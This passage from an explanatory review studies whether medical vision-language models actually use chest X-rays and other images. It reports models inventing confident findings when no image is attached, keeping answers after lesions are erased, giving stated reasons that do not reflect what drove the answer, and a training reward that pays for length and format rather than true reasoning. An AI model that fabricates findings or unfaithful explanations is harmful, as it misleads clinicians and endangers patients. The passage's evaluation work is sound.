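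Fluency also grew faster than accuracy on images. From the smallest version to the largest, the score on the exam-style test MedQA rose from 29% to 70%. On five chest X-ray findings, the AUROC rose only from 0.767 to 0.791, still below a specialised classifier's 0.813. Tu and colleagues suspect that the image encoder was the bottleneck, since the two larger versions shared one. A clinician who judged the largest version by how well it discussed medicine would have overestimated how well it read X-rays.

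Google publicised a test of the model's reports on 246 chest X-rays. For each image, one of four thoracic radiologists ranked four versions of the findings without knowing their source. One version was the original radiologist's, and the others came from three sizes of the model. In direct comparisons, the raters preferred the 84-billion-parameter version to the radiologist's report 40.5% of the time, so they usually preferred the radiologist's. The radiologist's report also ranked first most often, 37.1% of the time, compared with 25.8% for the best version of the model.

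The radiologists also marked errors, and found an average of 0.25 per report for that version, plus 0.12 omissions. The paper's introduction describes the 0.25 as clinically significant errors, but in the results section it covers all clinical errors, significant or not. The figure excludes references to an earlier scan or a second view that the model had never received, which Tu and colleagues treat as artifacts of training and count separately. Radiologists often write such comparisons, and the model learned to write them even when it had nothing to compare. A clinician who wants to question the system therefore needs to know that some of its sentences have no basis in the image.

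### How the models of 2026 compare with radiologists

Newer systems mostly combine the second and third designs. They join an encoder to a language model through a projector, as ELIXR did, and then train all the parts together, as Google did with Med-PaLM M.

The fullest recent comparison with radiologists comes from Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026), in *CheXthought*. They collected over 100,000 spoken readings of chest X-rays from 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries. They also had OpenAI's GPT 5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and MedGemma 1.5 write out their reasoning for 300 of the X-rays, half of them normal. Three other radiologists scored all the readings from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had produced them.

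| | Human readings | GPT 5.2 | MedGemma 1.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.67 | 4.25 | 4.17 | 4.03 |
| Reasons support the conclusion | 4.84 | 4.37 | 3.99 | 4.26 |
| Factual accuracy | 4.88 | 4.19 | 4.12 | 3.83 |
| Location | 4.88 | 3.79 | 4.34 | 3.50 |
| Overall | 4.81 | 4.14 | 4.13 | 3.89 |

The human readings scored higher than the models' on every measure, with the widest gaps in factual accuracy and location. The two general-purpose models scored lower for location on abnormal X-rays, where it matters most, than on normal ones. GPT 5.2 fell from 4.20 to 3.42, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.07 to 2.96. MedGemma 1.5, which Google trained on medical images, did better on abnormal X-rays. The general-purpose models were better at giving reasons that fitted their conclusions than at saying where things were, a combination that is hard to detect without looking at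 the image.

The blinding may have been imperfect, because transcripts of people talking may be easy to tell from model prose. The human standard is also uneven, since the radiologists in the dataset agreed closely about pneumothorax (0.92, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) but much less about pneumonia (0.30). Still, a score of about 4 out of 5 is less reassuring than it sounds. In a separate test on 600 X-rays, MedGemma 1.5 classified 58.5% correctly.

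OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, and the newest appear to read images better. *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* (2026) tested whether models can judge if two medical images line up, and only the most recent models did well in most scenarios. Even these got no more than 75% right when the images were shown as contours. *ClinFusion* (2026) reports that a specialised medical model matched or beat proprietary models at writing chest X-ray reports, but this comparison did not include radiologists.

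Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven leading systems 32 hard cases from real patients, and a panel of nineteen physicians reviewed the grades. The study found that the models stop reading an image at the first finding. Radiologists know they can make the same mistake, which is partly why they check every region in a fixed order. The cases are too few and too unusual to give an error rate for ordinary work. But a report that correctly describes one abnormality and leaves out a second would look complete to anyone who had not read the image independently.

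### Teaching a model to narrate

In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis*, Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in detail how they taught a model to write chain-of-thought explanations, which give its reasons step by step and end in a diagnosis. The model, NV-Reason-CXR, has 3 billion weights and began as a general vision-language model with no medical specialisation.

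The team first had radiologists read 100 chest X-rays aloud and voice their doubts. The radiologists followed a suggested order, from image quality and medical devices through the lungs and heart to the bones. Each reading took 7 to 12 minutes and produced one or two pages of text. The software also recorded where the radiologists pointed and let them draw boxes around what they were describing. This data would have linked the words to places in the image, but the team set it aside for later work and trained on the text alone.

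A hundred readings are too few to train on, so the team had a language model, GPT-OSS-120b, rewrite 100,000 ordinary hospital reports in the same style. The model was given only the text of each report, not the X-ray. In the published example, the original report has five sentences, which mention a chest tube, a small pneumothorax on the right, some fluid with a hazy area beside it, an enlarged heart and a clear left lung. The rewritten version covers the whole chest. It describes the windpipe as open and the collarbones, shoulder blades and ribs as normal, none of which the original mentions. It also places the pneumothorax at the lower lobe, where the original gives only the side.

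Most of these additions are probably true, because radiologists tend to leave out what is normal. But they are guesses based on what a report omits, worded as observations ("The clavicles, scapula, and ribs appear normal"). A model that trains on them learns to call the ribs normal whenever a radiologist's report would not have mentioned them. Myronenko and colleagues acknowledge that the longer text can introduce noise such as mild speculation, but they rely on volume and variety to outweigh it.

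The model was prepared for conversation in the same way. GPT-OSS-120b used the synthetic material to write about 500,000 follow-up questions and answers, with a short passage of "thinking" before each answer. The model therefore learned to answer questions such as "Where do you see the lesion?" from text that was based on other text.

An experiment in *CheXthought* gives some reason to worry about synthetic reasoning. Sharma and colleagues trained copies of one model on the same X-rays with different texts. The copy trained on human reasoning classified 52.3% of test images correctly, the copy trained on ordinary reports 50.5%, and the copy trained on reasoning written by GPT 5.2 only 25.0%. The original model, without this training, scored 40.3%, mainly by calling nearly everything normal. NVIDIA's synthetic text was better grounded because it was based on radiologists' reports, and NVIDIA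 trained its model further after using it.

### What the reward measures

The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's own attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For each X-ray, NV-Reason-CXR wrote 16 responses, each with its reasoning first and a list of findings at the end. Training then raised the probability of the responses that scored above the group's average and lowered the rest. The score, or reward, was

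reward = overlap × format + length

- **overlap** = the number of findings in both the model's list and the true list, divided by the number in either
- **format** = 1 if the markers around the reasoning and the answer each appear exactly once, and 0 otherwise
- **length** = 0 for responses of at least 400 tokens, and (L − 400) / 400 for a shorter response of L tokens

Suppose the true list of findings is pneumothorax, pleural effusion and support devices, and the model lists pleural effusion, support devices and an enlarged heart. Two findings are on both lists and four are on at least one, so the overlap is 0.5. The reward is 0.5 for 600 tokens of correctly formatted text and 0.25 for 300 tokens.

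Two responses that both give the right list in 600 tokens get a reward of 1, even if one correctly describes the edge of the collapsed lung on the right and the other describes it on the left, or infers a pneumothorax from the chest tube. The list has only 14 possible entries, none of which records a side, a size or a reason. Software extracted the "true" list from the hospital's report. The reward thus covers the list of findings, the format and the length of the response, but not whether the reasoning is true.

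The team added the length term because, without it, the model soon learned to cut its reasoning short once the list was correct, and dropped the remarks about airways, bones and other normal structures. Those remarks can help a reader see what the system covered. But if the model can leave them out and still get the list right, they contribute little to its conclusion, and it writes them because the reward penalises brevity.

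The reward may still favour true reasoning indirectly. The model writes the list after its reasoning, so if it has written that the heart is of normal size, it is less likely to list an enlarged heart. A false statement directly about one of the 14 entries will therefore often lead to a wrong list and a lower reward. The reward does not discourage false statements about location, severity or cause in this way. The team also removed a common safeguard, a penalty for departing from the text the model learned in the first stage, because they prioritised correct findings over style.

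The method improved the list. The team measured this with the F1 score, which is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the true positives, false positives and false negatives. Both missed findings and false alarms lower the score. The earlier example of a classifier with 18 correct flags, 98 false alarms and 2 misses would score 0.26. NV-Reason-CXR's average score over five common findings on 518 Stanford X-rays rose from 0.485 after the first stage to 0.606 after reinforcement learning. The reported score for Google's Med-Gemini was 0.483, and the team measured 0.494 for MedGemma. Scores for single findings ranged from 0.93 for support devices to 0.20 for fractures.

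Training on a quarter of the rewritten reports, followed by reinforcement learning, was enough to reach 0.598, so most of the reasoning text made little difference to the final list. The evaluation ignored the reasoning, so none of these scores measures it. The only direct check was a small study in which two radiologists rated the reasoning on ten X-rays, mostly favourably.

The paper also describes a failure in which NV-Reason-CXR reported a pneumothorax that was not there and, when asked for its evidence, cited a chest drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had found the same shortcut in a label-only classifier, and here a single question revealed it. Myronenko and colleagues count this as a benefit of transparency, but it is one case, and the model happened to give a reason that any radiologist would recognise as bad. Nothing in its training rewarded it for naming the drain rather than describing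 a nonexistent lung edge.

NVIDIA's CT model has a similar reward, with an added term for how the report is organised. The team says this term does not assess whether the prose is clinically correct. In 2025 the team wrote that its model's reasoning traces "reveal why a conclusion was reached", but in the CT paper, Myronenko and colleagues write that an explanation's plausibility does not establish that it faithfully represents the model's internal computation.

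## Whether the stated reasons come from the image

Suppose a chest X-ray shows a small pneumothorax on the right and the drain that doctors put in to treat it. A model reports a pneumothorax and gives a reason. The table lists four things that might have happened.

| Stated reason | What the answer depended on | Correct | Plausible | Faithful | Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The edge of the collapsed right lung is visible" | The lung edge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
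| "The edge of the collapsed right lung is visible" | The drain | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "There is a chest drain" | The drain | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| "The edge of the collapsed left lung is visible" | The right lung edge | No | Only to a reader who doesn't check | No | Yes |

The edge of the collapsed lung is the part of this X-ray that shows the disease. An answer based on the drain depends on the image but isn't grounded, because it doesn't depend on that edge. This matters at the next X-ray, when the lung has expanded again and the drain is still in. A model that relied on the lung edge will report that the pneumothorax has gone, while one that relied on the drain will report it again, perhaps with the same sentence about the lung edge.

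A radiologist can check whether a stated reason is correct by looking at the X-ray. It is harder to check whether the reason is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model used to reach its answer. A sentence about the right lung, for example, reads the same whichever feature the model used. To test faithfulness, someone has to change the image or the reason and see whether the answer changes.

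In an early study from 2024, Jin and colleagues had physicians read the reasons that GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, gave for its answers to clinical image challenges. According to *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026), more than a third of the model's correct answers came with flawed reasons, and the flaw was most often in how the model interpreted the image. GPT-4V is long out of date, and reading a correct reason can't show whether the model actually used it to reach its answer.

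### Questions about a missing image

One way to test whether a model's stated reasons come from the image is to leave the image out. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 200 questions about images without attaching any. They counted an answer as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty. On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time. Asked to interpret a chest X-ray that was not attached, GPT-5 listed clear lungs and a normal heart as findings and gave an impression of no acute abnormality. The questions covered 20 subjects, including handwriting and car number plates, so the 60% is not a rate for medical images.

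To see what models invent, the team asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without attaching any images. "Normal" was among the most frequent answers, but the model named diseases more often overall, including heart attacks and melanoma. The prompt misled the model by stating that one image was attached, but hospital software could do the same after a failed upload.

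Asadi and colleagues also examined benchmarks, the standard question sets that developers use to compare models. They define a model's mirage score as its accuracy without the images divided by its accuracy with them. On one set of 2,000 medical questions, GPT-5.1 got 43.9% right without images and 65.5% right with them, for a mirage score of 67%. Across four models and six benchmarks, the average was 70–80%, and medical benchmarks were at the upper end of the range.

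The mirage score does not correct for chance. Random guessing would get 20% on those 2,000 questions, which have five options each, and 50% on the yes/no questions in VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark. A model that scored 70% on those yes/no questions with images and guessed randomly without them would have a mirage score of 71%. Still, without images, GPT-5.1 answered more than twice as many of the five-option questions correctly as random guessing would, so many of the answers must be inferable from the question text.

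The team trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice set about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every leading vision-language model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. This was hardly a fair comparison of skill, because the radiologists had not studied 100,000 questions from the same source. Clinicians should worry more that the model also wrote plausible and often correct explanations, some of them indistinguishable from the reference ones, without ever seeing the images.

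None of this shows what a model does when it has the image. Asadi and colleagues claim that benchmark scores often don't show whether a model used the image, not that models never use images. They also found fewer mirages in ordinary chat apps than through developer interfaces, at least when the prompt didn't mention an attachment.

Ordinary training does little to prevent mirages. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, work out how much a model loses by ignoring the image. Write Q for the question, V for the image and A for the answer, and let H be the lowest average training penalty a model can reach from whatever stands after the bar. The cost of ignoring the image is then

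H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

Suppose every question is "Is there a pneumothorax?" and the answer is yes for 5% of the X-rays. A model that ignores the image can give "yes" a probability of 0.05 every time, for an average penalty of about 0.20. A model that reads every X-ray perfectly has a penalty of 0, so using the image lowers the penalty by about 0.20. If half the X-rays showed a pneumothorax, using the image would lower it by 0.69. For a yes/no question like this, the rarer the finding, the less training rewards a model for using the image. Training sets also contain no questions with missing or mismatched images, so a model never learns to decline to answer them.

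Later models differ widely in how often they offer a diagnosis when the image is missing. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) told three of them that an image was attached when none was, gave the patient's age, sex and race, and asked for a diagnosis. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always declined, while GPT-5.4 offered diagnoses for every combination of patient and image type. For the supposed chest X-ray of a 32-year-old Black man, GPT-5.4 named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, 77 times out of 100. Sarcoidosis is more common among Black Americans, so this answer will sometimes be correct, and a doctor may well find it plausible.

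Claude Opus 4.7 declined in most cases, but it diagnosed melanoma 94 times out of 100 when a 65-year-old white man asked about a "skin mole". When the prompt said "skin lesion" instead, it declined every time. In 62 of the 94 melanoma cases, it noted in its explanation that the image was missing but still entered melanoma in the separate diagnosis field. Hospital software that read only this field would miss the warning.

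A model might also answer from the text even when it has the image. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of this inside two open models. They labelled an answer mirage-like if the model gave nearly the same answer without the image. A simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to identify which of two paired answers was mirage-like, with up to 97% accuracy on VQA-RAD. The label is a rough proxy, since a model may use the image and still reach the answer it would have guessed without it. The researchers suggest that some mirages come from cues in the text and others from a false image that the model builds internally. Removing those cues from benchmarks would help only with the first kind.

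### Swapping X-rays between patients

A better test gives the model a real X-ray for which the correct answer is different. Lotfinia and colleagues ran this test on a label-only classifier and five vision-language models, using the same X-rays. They also included two language models that received only the question. Of their 2,548 yes/no questions, 1,852 asked whether an X-ray showed a particular finding, and the rest asked whether a sentence from a report was accurate.

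For the questions about findings, the test works like this:

1. Ask the question with the original X-ray, and keep only the answers that are correct.
2. Ask again with another patient's X-ray that has the opposite label. The answer should change. The share that does is the opposite-label flip rate.
3. Ask again with another patient's X-ray that has the same label. The answer should stay the same. The share that does is the unrelated-image answer rate.
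4. Subtract the share that changed in step 3 from the share that changed in step 2. The result is the swap specificity premium.

The subtraction is necessary because any change in the picture may cause a system to change its answer. The classifier, for example, got 1,337 of the 1,852 questions right. It changed about 796 of these answers (59.5%) when the label was reversed and about 237 (17.7%) when it was not, a difference of 41.8 points. A perfect reader would score 100, and a system that ignores the image would score 0.

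| System | Changed, opposite label | Changed, same label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only classifier (RAD-DINO) | 59.5% | 17.7% | 41.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.6% | 22.3% | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 53.5% | 23.9% | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4% | 25.7% | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15.0% | 13.6% | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0 |

(Gemma's difference covers only the questions it answered under both swaps, so it is slightly smaller than the subtraction would give.)

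The classifier's answers followed the image more closely than those of any vision-language model. Part of its lead may come from having trained on most of the replacement X-rays, though MedGemma had also trained on X-rays from the same hospital. LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered yes to every question whatever the X-ray showed. The three vision-language models that did use the image still kept about half of their correct answers after a replacement X-ray had made those answers wrong.

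The results differed widely between findings, which the averages don't show. The systems that used the image changed 67–92% of their correct answers on pneumonia and consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material) when the label was reversed. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, three of the four changed less than 6% of their correct answers. A clinician who had seen such a system respond well to pneumonia could easily expect too much of it on atelectasis.

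The questions about report sentences are closest to how a clinician might use a conversational system, and the classifier can't answer them. Gemma and Qwen were much more accurate on these questions than a text-only medical model. But most of the sentences contained an error, which favours a system that tends to answer no. When true and false sentences counted equally, neither model did significantly better than the text-only one.

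Swapping the whole image changes everything at once, so it doesn't show whether a model responds to the pneumothorax or to the drain. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore also blacked out the region where a radiologist had marked the finding. This changed 33.5% of MedGemma's correct answers, 29.8% of Gemma's, 17.5% of Qwen's and 6.3% of the classifier's. Covering an area of the same size elsewhere, usually the matching spot on the other side of the chest, changed fewer answers for all four models. In this test, the classifier depended least on the marked region, although its answers had followed the swapped images best.

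The classifier may have used legitimate evidence outside the marked region, so the 6.3% figure does not prove that it relied on a shortcut. When two radiologists took the same kind of test, covering the region changed 38.4% of one's correct answers and 13.3% of the other's. They could often work out the answer from the rest of the image, and the marked region did not always cover the main site of the disease.

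A system's confidence also doesn't show whether its answer is grounded. For all four systems that used the image, average confidence was lower on correct answers that changed when the marked region was covered than on correct answers that stayed the same. Qwen's averages were 82% and 94%, respectively.

On a balanced set of 200 X-rays, half with the finding and half without, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%. The eight systems, including the classifier, scored between 50% and 73%. The radiologists saw the images at a higher resolution, which may account for some of the gap. When every X-ray in a test set shows the finding, a system can outscore radiologists without using the image. On one such set of 80 X-rays, LLaVA-Med scored 100% by answering yes every time, while three radiologists scored between 59% and 81%.

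The audit's prompts required one-word answers, so it tested whether the answers were grounded, not whether any explanation was faithful. But if LLaVA-Med's answer doesn't depend on the X-ray, any explanation that cites the X-ray as the source of that answer is unfaithful, even if it describes the X-ray accurately.

### Erasing the disease in newer models

All eight systems in the audit were open models that researchers can run themselves. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*. They used software to replace the visible lesion with artificial tissue in 219 images, from colonoscopy frames to brain scans. As a control, they edited an area of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion alone. A model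 that uses the evidence should stop reporting the finding after the erasure and keep reporting it after the control edit.

The nine models were right on 83–89% of the images that still had their lesion, but they also reported the lesion on 41–62% of the images from which it had been erased. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate of these false reports at 41.1%, compared with 52.1% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 58.9% for GPT-6 Astra. Three of the models were tested further on a subset of cases, and they still reported many erased lesions when given a cautionary prompt or the highest reasoning setting. Accuracy on ordinary test images would not have revealed most of this, since all nine models scored within six points of each other on those images.

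None of the nine models reported a finding on a plain grey image. They returned requests for a better image instead, which is a marked improvement on the Mirage results, though the instructions here explicitly offered that option. The models therefore do respond to the image, but many of their answers don't seem to depend on the lesion.

The erasure may have left traces of the disease in some images. Gurram and colleagues had a radiologist and a gastroenterologist check a sample without knowing which images were edited, and the specialists still saw the finding on 16 of 36 erased images. On the 20 they accepted as clear, the models reported it 43% of the time, with a margin of error from 32% to 56%. The models reported 27% of erased polyps when the question named a polyp and 52% when it asked about any abnormality, though a yes to the broader question could have been correct if the image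 showed something else wrong. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but imperfect erasures and vague questions don't explain the whole effect.

### Whether the answer depends on the reasons

Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, tested whether a model's reasoning contributed to its answer by changing the reasoning, because changing the image can't show this. They had LLaVA-Med and MedGemma write out their reasons for answers to radiology questions, then altered one clinical detail, such as "present" to "absent" or "left" to "right". The model had to continue from the altered text as if the text were its own. If the reasoning contributes to the answer, the new answer should fit the altered detail.

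When the model's written reasons were altered, its answer followed the change in 73.5% of cases for LLaVA-Med and 61.6% for MedGemma. When the same altered text appeared as outside evidence, the figures were 33.3% and 55.9%. So the reasons these models write before answering usually affect the answer. Both models followed changes of side least often, so a model may write that fluid is on the left and then answer as if it were on the right.

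When a model's answer depends on its stated reasoning, that is only weak evidence that it used the image, because the reasoning can depend on little more than the question. LLaVA-Med followed its own reasoning most closely, yet in the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues it answered yes whatever the X-ray showed. When Bhowal and colleagues replaced the image with a grey one, both models relied on the text even more.

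A test without images gave a less favourable result. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, had six language models answer 150 medical exam questions and name the clinical facts behind each answer. The team then deleted the cited facts from each question one at a time. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer. The share was lower for correct answers (21%) than for wrong ones (40%).

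Bolla and colleagues take this as a sign that models reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. That may be so, but another explanation fits the numbers equally well. Easy questions, which models get right more often, tend to contain more clues than the answer requires. A patient with fever, a cough and a shadow on the lung probably has pneumonia even if you delete the cough from the description, and a doctor who cited all three would not be making up reasons. The test shows that a cited fact is often unnecessary for the answer, but the model may still have used it.

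### Pointing to the evidence

Because a sentence may not reflect the image, a system could mark the place each one refers to. Developers often do this with an attention map, which colours the parts of the image that the language model weighted most. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested whether the answer depends on these parts. They divided each X-ray into 256 patches, hid one patch at a time, and recorded how much the model's answer changed.

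For three versions of MedGemma, the correlation between the attention map and the image patches that affected the answer was slightly negative, between −0.05 and −0.17. On a second set of X-rays, it was slightly positive, at about 0.06. In both cases, a viewer could learn almost nothing from the bright areas about what the answer depended on. Two label-only classifiers passed the team's checks on whether their maps pointed to the disease. But one of them put only 21% of its map's weight inside the outlines that radiologists had drawn, about the same as the best map from a vision-language model, so the classifiers' advantage was small.

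Another approach is to train the model to locate its findings. In *Seeing Through Experts' Eyes*, Lee, Jing and colleagues (2026) recorded radiologists' eye movements as they read chest X-rays, and trained a model, GazeX, to examine the regions in a similar order. GazeX links each finding to a region, so a radiologist can look there and accept or reject the sentence. It located findings better than other general models, but its reports still contained many errors, with an F1 score for factual accuracy of 0.46 on the Massachusetts X-rays.

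Marking the right region makes a sentence easier to check, but it doesn't show that the model relied on that region. GazeX could draw a box around the lung edge after relying on the drain. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem more directly by introducing MedFocus, a method that alters one anatomical region at a time and measures the effect on the model's answer. The region it marks has therefore been shown to influence the answer.

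### Training models to need the image

Ahmed and colleagues tried to close the gap they had found in ordinary training. Their method pairs each question with the right image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same type and a wrong image of a different type. The model has to answer for the right image and decline for the other three. Across 10 base models, the mirage rate on blank and wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%.

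Blank images no longer caused any mirages. Most of the remaining errors came from wrong images of the right type, which in a hospital would mean another patient's X-ray. The method also made models decline some questions they should have answered. In four training runs of one model, this happened with 3.5% to 25% of valid images. At the upper end of that range, a radiologist would probably stop using the system.

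Software can check answers at the time of use, without retraining the model, by sending the question with and without the image and comparing the answers. Asadi and colleagues report that a system for heart images that used this kind of comparison, along with checks between different types of data, had no mirages and was no less accurate. But two matching answers don't prove that the model ignored the image, so the check could also hold back some sound answers.

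Gurram and colleagues trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on images with lesions erased. In the main test, it reported 9.6% of erased lesions, far fewer than any commercial model, and was right on 84.9% of the images with a lesion. On images from datasets outside its training data, it reported 8.3% of erased lesions but was right on only 47.6% of the images with a lesion, compared with 74.1% for Gemini 4 Argon.

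The more important test used unedited colonoscopy frames, pairing those that showed a polyp with frames from the same patient that didn't. MedScope-4B was no better at telling them apart than the model it started from. It had learned to respond to erasures, but the skill did not carry over to real differences between images. A version also trained on unedited frames did much better on pairs from a new hospital, though in the datasets that were new to the first version, it wrongly reported 22% of the erased lesions, more than the first version did.

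## Trust, and when it is warranted

### Three meanings of trust

In research on medical AI, "trust" can mean a feeling, a behaviour or a justified belief. Clinicians report the feeling when, for instance, they rate their confidence in a system as 4 out of 5. The behaviour, usually called reliance, is how they use the system's advice, such as changing a report to match it. Trust is warranted when the system is reliable enough at the particular task to justify the feeling or the behaviour.

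Whether a radiologist claims to trust a system, whether they rely on it, and whether that trust is warranted don't always go together. A radiologist who claims to distrust a system may follow it anyway at the end of a long shift. Another may fully trust a system that reads pleural effusions well but fractures badly, in which case the trust is warranted only for effusions.

If clinicians trust a system more because they can question it, patients benefit only if the extra trust goes to correct advice. Suppose a system says whether each of 100 X-rays shows a fracture and is right on 80. A radiologist decides correctly by accepting a correct answer or rejecting a wrong one.

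| The advice comes with | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label only | 68 | 8 | 80 |
| Reasons that help tell right from wrong | 74 | 4 | 90 |
| Reasons that only persuade | 74 | 14 | 80 |

The persuasive reasons produce the most reliance. The radiologist accepts 88 suggestions, compared with 76 when there is only a label, but makes no more correct decisions, because the six extra wrong suggestions cancel out the six extra right ones. In general:

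change in correct decisions = extra right advice accepted − extra wrong advice accepted

The formula counts cases rather than percentages, which matters when a system is usually right. Someone who accepted every answer would also score 80 here, and 95 with a system that was right 95 times. Blind trust can therefore raise average accuracy if the system is more accurate than its user. But a user who accepts everything never catches the system's errors, and the formula gives a missed cancer the same weight as a false alarm.

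*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) measured how often people accept right and wrong answers from a language model. High school graduates saw eight hard maths and science problems with the model's answers, half of which were wrong. Most participants knew enough to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problem. Each of the five groups had 25 people and saw a different kind of explanation.

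| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The paper concludes that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. Its figures support a milder conclusion, since every kind of explanation raised acceptance of right answers more than acceptance of wrong ones. False trust, which the paper defines as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest (47.3%) in the group that saw no explanation. Still, participants in every group accepted about half of the wrong answers. Each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements, so the apparent advantage of seeing both sides could be due to chance.

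Participants also rated whether the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said it did for 83% of the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written afterwards, but for only 56.5% of the answering model's own reasoning. They accepted 87% of the answers when they found that reasoning helpful and 36% when they didn't, but they judged only 56% correctly in the first case, compared with 67% in the second. Feeling that they understood the model was therefore a poor guide to whether its answer was right.

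### Automation bias in mammography

A radiologist, unlike these participants, can check the advice against the image. But radiologists are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and discount evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, reports that researchers first described this bias in aviation. The tendency may not be limited to advice from machines. The review cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

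In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists advice without explaining it in words. The radiologists assigned each of 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. They believed an AI system was suggesting a category, but the researchers had set the suggestions in advance. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists grounds to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

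When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time (82.3% for the very experienced). When it was wrong, the inexperienced were correct 19.8% of the time, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the very experienced 45.5%. The very experienced group had only five members. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion of too high a category, which in practice could send healthy women for further tests.

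The readers also relied on the system too little, and did not follow about a fifth of its correct suggestions. The inexperienced group would have scored higher overall by copying every suggestion. They accepted much of the wrong advice and rejected some of the right advice, so their problem was difficulty telling the two apart as much as too much trust.

According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the interface could also display a heat map, so the experiment is a baseline for advice that has no explanation in words but may have a visual one. It had no readings without AI, so it can't show how much of the drop came from wrong suggestions misleading readers and how much from right ones helping them. Sánchez adds that the 30% error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use, and that the readings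 had no consequences for patients. The size of the drop may not carry over to a clinic, but the experiment does show that long experience doesn't fully protect readers from wrong suggestions.

Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI. On cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without it to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers looked at such cases less often and more briefly. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so these figures don't give a rate for ordinary screening.

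A missed cancer is hard for any explanation to correct. When a label-only classifier misses one, it gives the reader no flag to question. A conversational system would probably write that the breast looks normal. The reader could check that statement, but might also find it more reassuring than the absence of a flag.

### When experience and training help

Experience seems to help doctors more when they have evidence to compare with the advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 radiology residents (doctors training in the specialty) read 15 invented breast cases. Each case described the imaging findings in words and gave an AI estimate of the cancer risk. For each case, half the residents saw a correct estimate and half saw a wrong one. The residents then recommended what to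 do next and rated their confidence in the estimate from 1 to 5.

| | Correct recommendation, right estimate | Correct recommendation, wrong estimate | Median confidence, right estimate | Median confidence, wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% | 4 | 3 |
| Advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% | 5 | 1 |

The advanced residents' trust was mostly warranted, both in their ratings and in their decisions. The early-stage residents had some doubts about the wrong estimates, but their recommendations still got worse. Their accuracy on cancer cases fell from 92% to 48%.

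The task was easier than reading a mammogram because the residents could compare the AI's number with findings that two radiologists had already checked, and because the wrong estimates differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points. A conversational system also supplies findings in words, but they come from the same model as the conclusion and may contain the same mistake. A radiologist who accepts those findings without looking at the image would not have the independent evidence that these residents had.

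General training in using AI may not be enough to protect physicians from its errors. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of such training. Half received language model suggestions that contained deliberate errors in three of six written cases, and they reasoned less accurately than those whose suggestions had no planted errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have reduced the harm. Sánchez thinks fluent language could make automation bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly.

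### Boxes against example images

The form of an explanation can change how doctors use advice. In 2022, a team led by computer scientists at Johns Hopkins University recruited 220 US physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Most were still in training. Each physician diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a supposed AI system called ChestAId:

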